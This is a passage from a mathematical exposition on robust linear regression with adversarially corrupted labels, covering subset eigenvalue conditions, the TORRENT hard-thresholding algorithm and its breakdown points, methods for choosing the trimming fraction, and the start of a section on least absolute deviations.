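The textbook *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes the ratio $\Lambda_\beta/\lambda_{1-\beta}$ as the effective condition number of the problem. Bhatia and colleagues' guarantee of exact recovery requires this ratio to be below $1/(1+\sqrt2) \approx 0.414$.

The constants hold for every subset because an adaptive adversary picks the worst one. If 10,000 points each have one standard normal feature $x$, the sum of $x^2$ is about 100 over 100 randomly chosen points and about 845 over the 100 points with the largest $|x|$.

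### The proof for normal features

Bhatia and colleagues prove that normal features satisfy both conditions with high probability. For standard normal features, it is enough to find an upper bound on $\Lambda_\beta$. The sum of squares over the points the learner keeps is the total minus the sum over the points it discards, so

$$\lambda_{1-\beta} \ge \lambda_{\min}(XX^\top) - \Lambda_\beta,$$

and $\lambda_{\min}(XX^\top)$ is close to $n$ when there are many more points than features.

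The proof starts with one fixed set of $m = \beta n$ points and one fixed direction $v$. The projections $x_i \cdot v$ are independent standard normal variables, so the sum of their squares has a chi-square distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2m}$. A standard tail bound, due to Laurent and Massart, is

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{i \in S}(x_i \cdot v)^2 > m + 2\sqrt{mu} + 2u\right) \le e^{-u} \quad \text{for every } u > 0.$$

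To cover all directions, the proof uses a grid of at most $18^p$ unit vectors such that every unit vector is within distance $1/6$ of one in the grid. If a bound on the deviation from $m$ holds at every grid vector, then 1.5 times that bound holds in every direction. A finer grid brings this factor closer to 1.

The last step covers all subsets. There are at most $(e/\beta)^{\beta n}$ sets of $\beta n$ points, and the probability that the bound fails for any of them is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This sum is below $\delta$ once

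$$u \ge \beta n \log\frac e\beta + p\log 18 + \log\frac1\delta.$$

The number of subsets matters far more than the number of directions unless $p$ is large. With 10,000 points and $\beta = 0.01$ there are about $6.5 \times 10^{241}$ subsets, while a grid for ten features has at most $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ directions. This is why the tolerable fraction does not shrink as $p$ grows, provided that $n$ remains much larger than $p$. In that case the terms with $p$ and $\delta$ are negligible, and the result is

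$$\frac{\Lambda_\beta}{n} \le \beta\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\log\frac e\beta} + 2\log\frac e\beta\right).$$

The bound that Bhatia and colleagues publish has a different form:

$$\Lambda_\beta \le \beta n\left(1 + 3e\sqrt{6\log\frac e\beta}\right) + O\left(\sqrt{np + n\log\frac1\delta}\right).$$

The main term of the paper's bound is of order $\beta\sqrt{\log(e/\beta)}$, which is too small for very small $\beta$. The proof takes the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by $\mu m$ to fall like $e^{-c\mu^2 m}$. The paper states this rate for $\mu$ below 1, but the union bound over subsets needs $\mu$ above 13, where the probability falls only like $e^{-c\mu m}$. The correct order is $\beta\log(e/\beta)$. For one normal feature, the large-sample value of $\Lambda_\beta/n$ is the share of the sum of squares that lies beyond the cutoff, which is also about $2\beta\log(1/\beta)$ for small $\beta$.

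| $\beta$ | Large-sample value of $\Lambda_\beta/n$ | Union bound with the chi-square tail | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 8.45% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 65% | over 100% |

At any $\beta$ that could arise in practice, the published bound is too high, so the slip does little harm. The corruption index of 1/65 that Bhatia and colleagues give for their method still holds after the correction. At $\beta = 1/65$ the corrected bound is 24 percent, below the 29 percent that a ratio of 0.414 allows.

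Even the corrected bound is twice the large-sample value at $\beta = 0.01$, because it adds up the failure probabilities of subsets that overlap heavily. In any one direction $v$, the worst subset is the set of points with the largest $|x \cdot v|$.

### Other sub-Gaussian features

In the appendix to their 2015 paper, Bhatia and colleagues extend the argument to any sub-Gaussian distribution with sub-Gaussian norm $K$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Apart from terms that become negligible when $n$ is much larger than $p$, their bound is

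$$\frac{\Lambda_\beta}{n} \le \beta\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) + \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{c_K}\log\frac e\beta},$$

where $c_K$ is a positive constant that depends only on $K$. The square root now covers $\beta$ as well, which makes the bound looser. At $\beta = 0.01$, $\sqrt{\beta\log(e/\beta)}$ is 0.24, while $\beta\log(e/\beta)$ is 0.056. The looser form is also large enough, up to constants, to cover the correct order.

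For strong convexity, they choose a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and require

$$\beta \le \epsilon\,\frac{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\log\frac e\beta \le c_K\,\epsilon^2\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)^2.$$

Then $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is at least $(1-2\epsilon)\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,n$, apart from smaller terms. Both left-hand sides go to zero with $\beta$, so for every sub-Gaussian distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, some positive fraction of false labels is tolerable. The theorem gives no universal value for this fraction, which can be very small when $K$ is large or when the features vary much less in some directions than in others.

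### What whitening removes

Part of this dependence comes from the choice of units. If we record one of two independent standard normal features in units a hundred times smaller, its variance rises by a factor of 10,000. With $\epsilon = 1/4$, the first requirement then allows only one false label in 40,000, even though the change of units does not affect the least squares predictions or residuals.

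Whitening removes this part. It replaces each $x$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, so the new features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the coefficients also change from $w$ to $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, every prediction stays the same. A method that uses only least-squares fits and residuals therefore keeps the same points with or without whitening, so the proof can use the whitened features even if the learner never computes them and $\Sigma$ is unknown.

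After whitening, both eigenvalues in the requirements equal 1, and only the sub-Gaussian norm of the whitened features remains. For normal features, this norm is the same for every $\Sigma$, so the tolerable fraction does not depend on the covariance.

The condition number $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ can still matter when the method must run fast or the features are corrupted. Adil and colleagues call the best trade-off among condition number, corruption rate, sample size and running time under strong contamination "widely open", and they address it for normal features with unknown covariance.

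Whitening can also increase the sub-Gaussian norm. For example, a 0/1 indicator for a category that contains one point in a thousand is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian with a modest norm. Its standard deviation is about 0.032, so whitening raises its value on the rare points from 1 to about 32. In a sample of 10,000, about ten points carry all the information about the category's coefficient. An adversary who makes six of their labels consistently false can determine the estimate of that coefficient by corrupting 0.06 percent of the data.

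### What one heavy-tailed feature does

In large samples with a single feature of variance 1, $\Lambda_\beta/n$ and $\lambda_{1-\beta}/n$ are shares of the sum of squares that add up to 1. The ratio $\Lambda_\beta/\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is below 0.414 exactly when the $\beta n$ points with the largest squared values have less than 29.3 percent of the sum of squares. This share can be computed from the feature's distribution, and it equals $\beta$ if the feature only takes the values plus and minus 1.

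| Distribution of the feature | Share of the largest 1% of points | Largest $\beta$ that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.45% | 5.4% |
| Laplace | 16% | 2.6% |
| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 36% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the largest fraction of corrupted labels for which this condition guarantees recovery, though a method may tolerate more. The Laplace and $t$ distributions are not sub-Gaussian, but they still allow a positive fraction of corrupted labels in large samples. The sub-Gaussian assumption matters for finite-sample bounds with many features, because the union bound over subsets and directions requires tail probabilities that fall exponentially.

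With still heavier tails, no positive fraction satisfies the condition. Suppose $\Pr(|x| > s) = 1/s$ for $s \ge 1$, roughly the pattern that city populations follow. In a typical sample of 1,000 points, the largest value is about 1,000, the next about 500, and the $i$-th largest about $1000/i$. The sum of squares is then about

$$1000^2\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \frac1{16} + \cdots\right) \approx 1.64 \times 10^6.$$

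The largest point accounts for 61 percent of this sum, and the five largest account for 89 percent. If the true slope is 1 and the adversary sets those five labels to 0, the least-squares slope falls to 0.11. With a normal feature, the same attack on the five largest of a thousand points would leave the slope at about 0.95.

A larger sample does not help, because the series converges. With 100,000 points, the largest five still have about 89 percent of the sum of squares, although they are only 0.005 percent of the data. One false label is enough to violate the condition at any sample size. Some methods can still work. Without dense noise, the median of the ratios $y_i/x_i$ recovers the exact slope if fewer than half the labels are false, and some methods for many features discard or reweight extreme points before fitting.

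Heavy-tailed noise is easier to handle than heavy-tailed features. A learner can treat a label with extreme noise as one more corrupted label, whereas an extreme feature value multiplies the effect of whatever the adversary adds to the label. *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Wang, 2022) allows heavy-tailed noise and an adversary who knows all the data, but still assumes sub-Gaussian features.

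### Checking a given dataset

The theorems apply to features drawn at random from a suitable distribution, but a practitioner has one dataset and wants to know its constants. Computing them directly requires checking every subset of the relevant size, and with 1,000 points and $\beta = 0.05$ there are about $10^{85}$ such subsets.

Halder and colleagues write that conditions of this kind are "widely reported to be NP-hard to verify". The proofs they cite concern the restricted isometry property, a compressed sensing condition that limits how much a matrix can stretch or shrink vectors with few nonzero entries. Bandeira, Dobriban and Mixon (2012) prove in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that testing a matrix for this property is NP-hard, and Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*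 that computing its best constants is also NP-hard. However, that property concerns subsets of the features, while strong convexity and smoothness here concern subsets of the data points.

The strong convexity constant $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is zero exactly when some nonzero direction $v$ has $x_i \cdot v \ne 0$ on at most $\beta n$ points. Deciding whether such a direction exists, a problem that Halder and colleagues use, is NP-complete, so it is NP-hard even to tell whether $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is positive.

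A practitioner can still check particular directions. After whitening the features with their sample covariance, one can add up the $\beta n$ largest values of $(x_i \cdot v)^2$ for a chosen $v$, which gives the exact share for that direction. A large share reveals a problem, but finding only small shares does not rule out a problem in an untested direction.

To rule it out, one needs an upper bound that covers all directions and subsets. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, give one that a computer can calculate quickly. They first rescale the data so that $XX^\top$ is the identity matrix. For any set $T$ of $k$ points,

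$$\lambda_{\max}(X_T X_T^\top) \le \sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in T}(x_i \cdot x_j)^2}.$$

The right-hand side still depends on $T$, but we can easily bound it for every set of $k$ points. We form an $n \times n$ table of the values $(x_i \cdot x_j)^2$, add the $k$ largest entries in each row, and then add the $k$ largest row totals. The square root of this sum, $M$, is the upper bound. With $k = \beta n$ and in the rescaled coordinates, $\Lambda_\beta \le M$ and $\lambda_{1-\beta} \ge 1 - M$. If $M$ is below 0.293, the ratio is therefore below 0.414, with no assumption about where the features came from.

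However, $M$ can be much larger than the true constant when there are many features. For well-behaved features, the diagonal entries of the table are about $p^2/n^2$ and the others about $p/n^2$, so $M$ is at least about $\sqrt{kp^2 + k^2p}\,/n$. $M$ reaches 1, where it no longer gives a guarantee, by the time $k$ is about $n/\sqrt p$, or earlier if $n$ is not much larger than $p$. With 100 features and plenty of data, this threshold is at most a tenth of the points.

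Rubinstein and Hopkins use $M$ for a related purpose, to bound how many points someone would have to remove to change a conclusion from least squares. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) points out that the direct way to find this number is to run a separate regression for every subset. Greedy searches are much faster, but *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) gives examples in which they miss a small set of decisive points.

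In one regression from a published economics study of cash transfers, removing 5 of 4,543 points reverses the sign of the estimated effect. In a study of whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, earlier searches found 110 of 3,895 points whose removal reverses the conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that removing 0.7 percent of the points or fewer cannot reverse it. Such a proof covers only the removal of points. For false labels, the useful part is the bound $M$ on the features.

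Categories need a separate check because once $k$ reaches the size of the smallest category, removing that category's samples leaves its coefficient undetermined, and $M$ can no longer be below 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this problem with a second algorithm that first adjusts the other features and the labels for the category, so it can still certify the coefficients of the other features. An adversary who can change half of the labels in a category can make that category's own coefficient impossible to recover.

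## Refitting after discarding the largest residuals

Exact trimming is slow because it searches for the best set of points and the best coefficients together. Either is easy to find when the other is fixed. The best set for given coefficients contains the points with the smallest residuals, and least squares finds the best coefficients for a given set. TORRENT, the algorithm that Bhatia and colleagues introduced in 2015, alternates between these two steps.

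### The algorithm

The learner first chooses a fraction $\beta$ of the points to discard, which should be at least $\alpha$. TORRENT then runs as follows:

1. Fit least squares to all $n$ points.
2. Compute the residual of every point under the current fit, including points discarded earlier.
3. Keep the $(1-\beta)n$ points with the smallest absolute residuals. This step is the *hard thresholding*.
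4. Fit least squares to the kept points and go back to step 2, until the kept residuals are below a chosen tolerance or the set stops changing.

Step 2 covers all the points again, so a correct point that the algorithm discarded in one round can return in the next. Neither step 3 nor step 4 can increase the sum of squared residuals on the kept points. There are finitely many possible sets of kept points, so the sum eventually stops decreasing, though the algorithm may stop at the wrong set.

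Statisticians had long used the same alternation to approximate least trimmed squares, usually from many starting points. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (Shin and Park, 2026) describes this procedure for least trimmed squares with a penalty on the coefficients. The penalized version has a breakdown point of $(n-h+1)/n$ if the fit keeps $h$ of the $n$ points, regardless of the number of features. With $h = 0.75n$, this is about 25 percent.

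These figures apply to the exact minimum, which repeated refitting may not find. In *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) note that FAST-LTS, the most widely used program, is not guaranteed to find it, and that a worse solution may not have the same statistical properties. Earlier exact solvers could handle about 100 points and 10 features. Their solver gets within 1 percent of the optimum in a minute on synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

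Bhatia and colleagues proved that the simple alternation, started once from ordinary least squares, finds $w^*$ if few enough labels are false.

### Three runs on the running example

In the running example, the true slope is 1, there is no noise, and the adversary sets the labels of the outermost points to 0. If the current slope is $w$, a correct label has residual $(1-w)|x|$ and a false one has residual $w|x|$. The table gives the slopes in a large sample with $\beta = \alpha$.

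| Fit | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.20$ | $\alpha = 0.23$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all points | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After one correction | 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| After two | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| After three | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

At 5 percent, the false labels have residuals of at least $0.72 \times 1.96 = 1.41$ after the first fit and the correct ones have residuals of at most $0.28 \times 1.96 = 0.55$, so the algorithm discards exactly the false labels.

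At 20 percent corruption, the first slope is so low that many false labels fit better than correct ones. The algorithm keeps the false labels with $|x|$ up to 1.81 and discards the correct ones with $|x|$ above 0.97. But it also discards the false labels with larger $|x|$, which have the most influence, and the slope rises a little. Once the slope passes one half, every false label has a larger residual than every correct one, and the next fit is exact.

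At 23 percent corruption, errors in each fit make the next fit worse until the slope settles at 0.12. There the algorithm keeps every false label and discards only correct points, those with $|x|$ between 0.74 and 1.20. The change from recovery to failure occurs just below 21 percent corruption.

The adversary can make the error from this collapse arbitrarily large. If it puts the false labels on the line $y = (1-c)x$ instead of $y = 0$, the residuals and errors are $c$ times as large, so the algorithm keeps the same points. The final error at 23 percent is then $0.88c$.

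### Why the false labels lose their influence

The convergence proof tracks the size of the corruption that remains in the kept set. Let $S$ be the set kept in one round and $S'$ the set kept in the next, and let $u = w - w^*$ be the error of the fit to $S$. Let $B = \|b_S\|_2$ and $B' = \|b_{S'}\|_2$ be the sizes of the remaining corruption, and let $q = \Lambda_\beta/\lambda_{1-\beta}$ be the ratio of the two subset constants. Without dense noise, the subset conditions imply $\|u\|_2 \le \sqrt{\Lambda_\beta}\,B/\lambda_{1-\beta}$.

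The residual of point $i$ is $b_i - x_i \cdot u$. No set of the same size has a smaller sum of squared residuals than $S'$. The set of all correct points is at least as large, because $\beta \ge \alpha$, so its sum is at least as large too. Let $F$ be the false labels in $S'$ and $C$ the correct points outside it. Removing the points that the two sets share leaves

$$\sum_{i \in F}(b_i - x_i \cdot u)^2 \le \sum_{i \in C}(x_i \cdot u)^2.$$

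A false label can therefore stay only if its residual is comparable to those of the correct points it displaces. Expanding the left side and dropping a term that only helps gives

$$B'^2 \le \sum_{i \in C}(x_i \cdot u)^2 + 2\sum_{i \in F} b_i\,(x_i \cdot u).$$

Both $F$ and $C$ have at most $\beta n$ points, so the sum of $(x_i \cdot u)^2$ over either is at most $\Lambda_\beta\|u\|_2^2$, which is at most $q^2B^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

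$$B'^2 \le q^2B^2 + 2qBB', \qquad\text{so}\qquad B' \le (1+\sqrt2)\,q\,B.$$

If $(1+\sqrt2)\,q < 1$, the remaining corruption shrinks in every round to at most that fraction of its previous size. It consists of the adversary's original $b_i$, whose sizes are fixed. Once the bound on its size falls below the smallest nonzero $|b_i|$, no corrupted label can remain, and the next fit recovers $w^*$ exactly.

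Applying the triangle inequality to the inequality between $F$ and $C$ gives a slightly better factor: $B' \le 2\sqrt{\Lambda_\beta}\,\|u\|_2 \le 2qB$. Bhatia and colleagues use this shortcut for the gradient version of the algorithm but not for full refitting.

### How much corruption TORRENT tolerates

For normal features, Bhatia and colleagues verify the condition up to $\beta = 1/190$ with a simple tail bound and state that a sharper chi-square bound extends it to $1/65$, or about 1.5 percent. The contraction factor is then below $9/10$, and $10\log\left(\|b\|_2/(\sqrt n\,\epsilon)\right)$ rounds are enough for an error of $\epsilon$. If the corruptions have a root mean square of 1,000 over all the points and the target error is one millionth, that is about 207 rounds.

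In large samples, the condition itself holds up to 5.4 percent, well beyond $1/65$ (about 1.5 percent). Replacing the factor $1+\sqrt2$ with 2 allows the outermost points to have up to one third of the sum of squares, which raises the limit to 6.5 percent.

An attack that is better than the one in the running example defeats TORRENT from about 12.3 percent. It uses one false label to misplace the first fit and the rest to hold it there. Take $\alpha = 0.15$ with one normal feature, and suppose the adversary wants the slope $1-c$ instead of 1:

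- A single enormous false label moves the first least-squares slope to exactly $1-c$.
- On the outermost 15 percent of the points, which have $|x|$ above 1.44, the adversary places the labels $0.765c$ beyond the wrong line, on the side away from the true one.
- The correct labels have residuals $c|x|$. The algorithm discards the enormous label and the correct points with $|x|$ between 1.04 and 1.44, because these have the largest residuals.
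- Among the kept points, the correct labels pull the slope up with total strength $0.217cn$, and the false labels pull it down with the same strength.

The next fit is again $1-c$, so the algorithm stays there. Suggala and colleagues give the general condition for getting stuck, which is that least squares on the points kept at $w$ returns $w$. In this attack, let $a$ and $t$ be the cutoffs beyond which fractions $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$ of the points lie. The adversary can balance the two pulls if

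$$\mathbb{E}\left[x^2;\,|x| < a\right] < a\,\mathbb{E}\left[|x|;\,|x| > t\right],$$

where each expectation counts only the points in the stated range. For a normal feature, this holds from about 12.3 percent upward.

| Result for TORRENT with normal features, no noise and $\beta = \alpha$ | Corruption index |
|---|---|
| Recovery proved with the simple tail bound | 0.5% |
| Recovery proved with the sharper tail bound | 1.5% |
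| Published condition holds in large samples | up to 5.4% |
| Condition with factor 2 holds in large samples | up to 6.5% |
| Attack with one misplacing label succeeds | from 12.3% |
| Attack in the running example succeeds | from just below 21% |

The breakdown point in large samples therefore lies between 6.5 and 12.3 percent. Exhaustive search tolerates almost half.

### Dense noise

With noise on every label, the published guarantee is much weaker, both in the corruption it allows and in the error it leaves. The refit fits the kept points at least as well as the true coefficients do. Bhatia and colleagues use this and the triangle inequality to obtain

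$$\|u\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{1-\beta}}}\left(\|\varepsilon\|_2 + B\right).$$

Comparing the sets $F$ and $C$ as before gives $B' \le 2\sqrt{\Lambda_\beta}\,\|u\|_2 + \sqrt2\,\|\varepsilon\|_2$. The two bounds combine to

$$B' \le \eta B + (\eta + \sqrt2)\,\|\varepsilon\|_2, \qquad \eta = 4\sqrt{\Lambda_\beta/\lambda_{1-\beta}}.$$

Now $\eta$ must be below 1, so the ratio $q$ must be below $1/16$ instead of 0.414. The outermost $\beta n$ points must therefore account for less than $1/17$ (5.9 percent) of the sum of squares. For normal features, this limits $\beta$ to about 0.63 percent, or one false label in 160.

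Repeating the step many times and substituting the result into the first bound gives a final error of at most

$$\frac{2(1+\sqrt2)}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\|\varepsilon\|_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{1-\beta}}}.$$

The published proof has the constant $4 + 2\sqrt2$ but omits the factor $1/(1-\eta)$ from summing the rounds, so its constant is too small when $\eta$ is above about 0.3. With this factor included, the bound is still a constant times $\sigma$.

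The constant is large. With one false label in 800, $\eta$ is one half and the bound is $9.7\sigma$, while the error floor at that corruption level is $0.004\sigma$. Even with no false labels, the bound does not go to zero, because the first inequality treats the noise on all $n$ labels as if it pushed in one direction and so allows an error of about $2\sigma$.

This weakness belongs to the proof and not to the algorithm. A better bound starts from the exact error of the refit,

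$$u = (X_SX_S^\top)^{-1}X_S(b_S + \varepsilon_S).$$

The noise term $X_S\varepsilon_S$ equals $X\varepsilon$ minus the contribution of the discarded points. The first part averages out and adds only an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. The second involves just $\beta n$ noise terms, whose combined size is at most that of the $\beta n$ largest. For normal noise, these have the same share of the total sum of squares as the outermost points have for a normal feature. With the factor-2 comparison of $F$ and $C$, the final error in large samples is at most

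$$\frac{3q}{1-2q}\,\sigma + O\left(\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\right).$$

For small $\beta$, $q$ is about $2\beta\log(1/\beta)$, so with $\beta = \alpha$ the error is of order $\sigma\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$. The bound is $0.05\sigma$ when one label in 800 is false and $0.34\sigma$ when 1 percent are false. It holds whenever $q$ is below one half, which again allows up to 6.5 percent of the labels to be false.

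Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of the same order for sub-Gaussian features and a close relative of TORRENT in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. Their algorithm first discards the $\alpha n$ points whose labels are largest in absolute value, then alternates between refitting and keeping the $(1-2\alpha)n$ points with the smallest residuals. They credit an earlier bound of order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ to Pensia, Jog and Loh.

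### Cheaper refits and sparse coefficients

With many features, solving a least-squares problem in every round is expensive. TORRENT-GD, the gradient version, instead takes one step downhill on the squared error of the kept points:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{1}{\Lambda_{1-\beta}}\,X_S\left(X_S^\top w - y_S\right).$$

Each round takes little computation, but more rounds are needed. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the milder update helps under dense noise because it does not fully fit the current set while that set still contains corrupted labels.

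The guarantee for the gradient version has a stricter requirement on the features. Unlike the guarantee for full refitting, it requires $\lambda_{1-\beta}/\Lambda_{1-\beta}$ to be at least $3/4$, so the variance in the most variable direction can be at most about $4/3$ of the variance in the least variable one. Strongly correlated features violate this condition unless the learner whitens them first.

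The hybrid, TORRENT-HYB, takes gradient steps while the kept set is changing a lot and switches to full refits once it is stable. Suppose a full refit shrinks the error measure by a factor $\eta_{\mathrm{FC}}$ and a gradient step by $\eta_{\mathrm{GD}}$. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the hybrid converges for any order of the two steps if $2\,\eta_{\mathrm{FC}}\,\eta_{\mathrm{GD}} < 1$. The 2 comes from switching between two measures of progress. If $\eta_{\mathrm{GD}} = 3/4$, for example, the condition requires $\eta_{\mathrm{FC}} < 2/3$.

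A fourth version, TORRENT-HD, is for problems with more features than data points, where $w^*$ has only $s^*$ nonzero coefficients. It limits each refit to a fixed number of nonzero coefficients, possibly more than $s^*$. The number of data points then needs to grow like $s^*\log p$ times the condition number of the covariance, rather than like $p$.

The theorem for TORRENT-HD requires $4\Lambda/\lambda < 1$, where both constants now cover only sparse directions. Bhatia and colleagues state the same tolerance of $1/65$ for normal features, but the last step of their proof checks $2\Lambda/\lambda < 1$ instead. The stated tolerance still holds in large samples, where $4\Lambda/\lambda < 1$ is satisfied for corruption up to about 3 percent.

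### Experiments with random and adversarial corruption

In the 2015 experiments, TORRENT succeeded at far higher corruption levels than these theorems cover. Bhatia and colleagues drew normal features and a random $w^*$ of length 1, then corrupted a random set of $\alpha n$ labels by adding to each an error drawn uniformly from $-5$ to $5$ times the largest clean label. To map where the method succeeded, they ran each setting 100 times and counted a relative error below $10^{-4}$ as a success. They averaged their other results over 20 runs.

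With 50,000 features and 40 percent of the labels corrupted, the hybrid version was more accurate than the best solver for a method based on absolute errors, and more than 20 times as fast. In the sparse setting, with $n = 5s^*\log p$, TORRENT-HD recovered $w^*$ with up to 70 percent of the labels corrupted. It needed about five rounds to identify the points with correct labels.

TORRENT could succeed with 70 percent of the labels corrupted, well past the limit of one half for an adaptive adversary, only because the corruption was random. The errors had both signs and largely cancelled in the first fit, and they were large enough to stand out afterwards. When Bhatia and colleagues widened the range of the errors from 1 to 20 times the largest clean label, TORRENT became more accurate.

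*Robust Bayesian Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Fan, Li and Hu, 2022) tested TORRENT against an adversary that uses the data. The adversary searches for false coefficients that already fit a large part of the data well, then changes the remaining labels to match them exactly. The tests used 1,000 points with 200 features and 2,000 points with 100 features. TORRENT did poorly both with and without dense noise. Its results were close to those of a related thresholding method that broke down once more than 20 percent of the labels were false.

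In another experiment, an attack similar to the one in the running example set the labels of the points with the longest feature vectors to 0. TORRENT withstood it well, especially without noise, but failed more easily when there were many features and few points.

This attack is much weaker with many features than with one. With 100 normal features, the squared length of a feature vector varies by only about 14 percent from point to point. The longest 20 percent of the vectors account for about 24 percent of the sum of squares of $x \cdot w^*$, compared with 65 percent with a single feature. An adversary that knows $w^*$ would do better to rank the points by $|x \cdot w^*|$.

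### Choosing how many points to discard

All these guarantees require $\beta \ge \alpha$, but the learner rarely knows $\alpha$. If $\beta < \alpha$, at least $(\alpha-\beta)n$ false labels remain in every fit. In the running example with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the slope settles at 0.95 instead of 1. If the adversary moves the false labels to the line $y = (1-c)x$, the error is about $0.05c$, which grows without bound as $c$ increases.

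If $\beta$ is too large, the algorithm discards correct points. *Robust Regression via Heuristic Hard Thresholding* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on data with randomly placed false labels. Its F1 score combines the fraction of kept points that are correct with the fraction of correct points that are kept. The table gives the scores for 4,000 points and 100 features, without dense noise.

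| False labels | $\beta$ exact | $\beta$ off by 25% | Off by 50% | Off by 80% | $\beta$ estimated in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 40% | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.994 |

The low scores are less serious than they look. With 40 percent false labels and $\beta$ set to 60 percent, a method that removes every false label still keeps two thirds of the correct ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. The other scores for a wrong $\beta$ also match an overestimate with every false label removed. Without dense noise, least squares on the kept points would still be exact. With dense noise, the loss of correct labels matters, and Zhang and colleagues found that an error of 50 percent in $\beta$ then roughly doubled the error in the coefficients.

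The last column comes from their own method, which sorts the residuals in every round and looks for where they start to rise steeply, assuming that false labels have much larger residuals than correct ones. This works for large random errors, but an adaptive adversary can avoid creating a steep rise. The formula also adds 1 to each residual to avoid a zero, so the cutoff depends on the units of the labels.

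Users of least trimmed squares usually fix the fraction of points to keep at a cautious value. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) describes keeping 75 percent as typical. A standard R routine keeps only about half by default, according to *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression* (2025).

A fit that keeps few points can still be poor. The 2025 paper gives an example with 160 highly correlated points, 30 percent of them contaminated, in which the trimmed fit is as bad as ordinary least squares. In another example, with seven points, the trimmed sum of squares is lower for the wrong line than for the right one, so even an exact solver would return the wrong line. A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that the error stays bounded.

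The version that Meng and colleagues solve replaces the count with a penalty $\mu$ for each discarded point. The optimal solution discards a point when its absolute residual exceeds $\sqrt{2\mu}$, so the number discarded depends on the data. The learner then has to judge how large an ordinary error can be, which may be easier than guessing how many labels are false. (Suggala and colleagues also use a threshold that adapts to the residuals, for an oblivious adversary.)

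Many recent methods still assume the number of corruptions is known. One is *RobustLDS*, which extends trimmed least squares to time series. Each observation in a time series is both the label for the previous step and the features for the next, so one corrupted observation can affect two equations, and the method has to drop both. It also starts from a fit to the contaminated data, and the alternation is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer from there. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) applies the same loop to any model with a loss for each sample, and also requires the fraction to keep as an input.

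### Adding prior information

A learner who already has a rough idea of the coefficients, for example from an earlier experiment, can use it to keep the first fits from going far wrong. Fan and colleagues add a penalty to each refit,

$$(w - w_0)^\top M\,(w - w_0),$$

where $w_0$ is the prior guess and the matrix $M$ sets its weight. Their method, TRIP, estimates the corruptions $b_i$ directly and subtracts them from the labels, keeping only the largest estimates in each round.

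The penalty relaxes the convergence condition because the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top + M$ replaces that of $XX^\top$ in the denominator. The paper's approximate formula for normal features gives a proven tolerance of about 0.45 percent without a prior and 1.1 percent when the prior has as much weight as the data. These figures come from the same loose tail bound as the $1/190$ for TORRENT, so the real tolerance is probably higher.

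A wrong prior, however, biases the result. If the prior's weight grows in proportion to $n$, the bound includes a bias of order $\sqrt\alpha\,\|w^* - w_0\|_2$, which more data does not remove. A second method, BRHT, also reduces the weight of poorly fitting points during each refit, so it can work with a weaker prior.

In the experiments, the prior guess was at distance 0.5 from a true vector of length 1. BRHT had the smallest errors under the adaptive attack, where TORRENT did poorly. When the false labels were placed at random, TRIP's stronger prior made its estimates worse than those of thresholding without a prior. Fan and colleagues suggest choosing the weight by cross-validation, but the held-out data also contain false labels, so an adversary can influence the choice.

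## Minimizing absolute errors and the threshold of 23.9 percent

TORRENT deals with false labels by discarding points and refitting. Least absolute deviations, or *L1 regression*, keeps every point and limits how hard each one can pull on the fit. It picks the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i - x_i \cdot w|.$$

The learner doesn't have to choose a starting point or a number of points to discard, so it doesn't need to know $\alpha$. It can find the minimum by solving a linear program that assigns each point an allowance $t_i$, requires the point's residual to lie between $-t_i$ and $t_i$, and minimizes the total allowance. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with many features.

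### Why a large error pulls less

Under least squares, a point pulls on the coefficients in proportion to its residual, so a label a million units from the fit pulls a million times harder than a label one unit away. Under L1 regression, the strength of the pull depends only on the features, so moving a false label further from the fit on the same side makes no difference.

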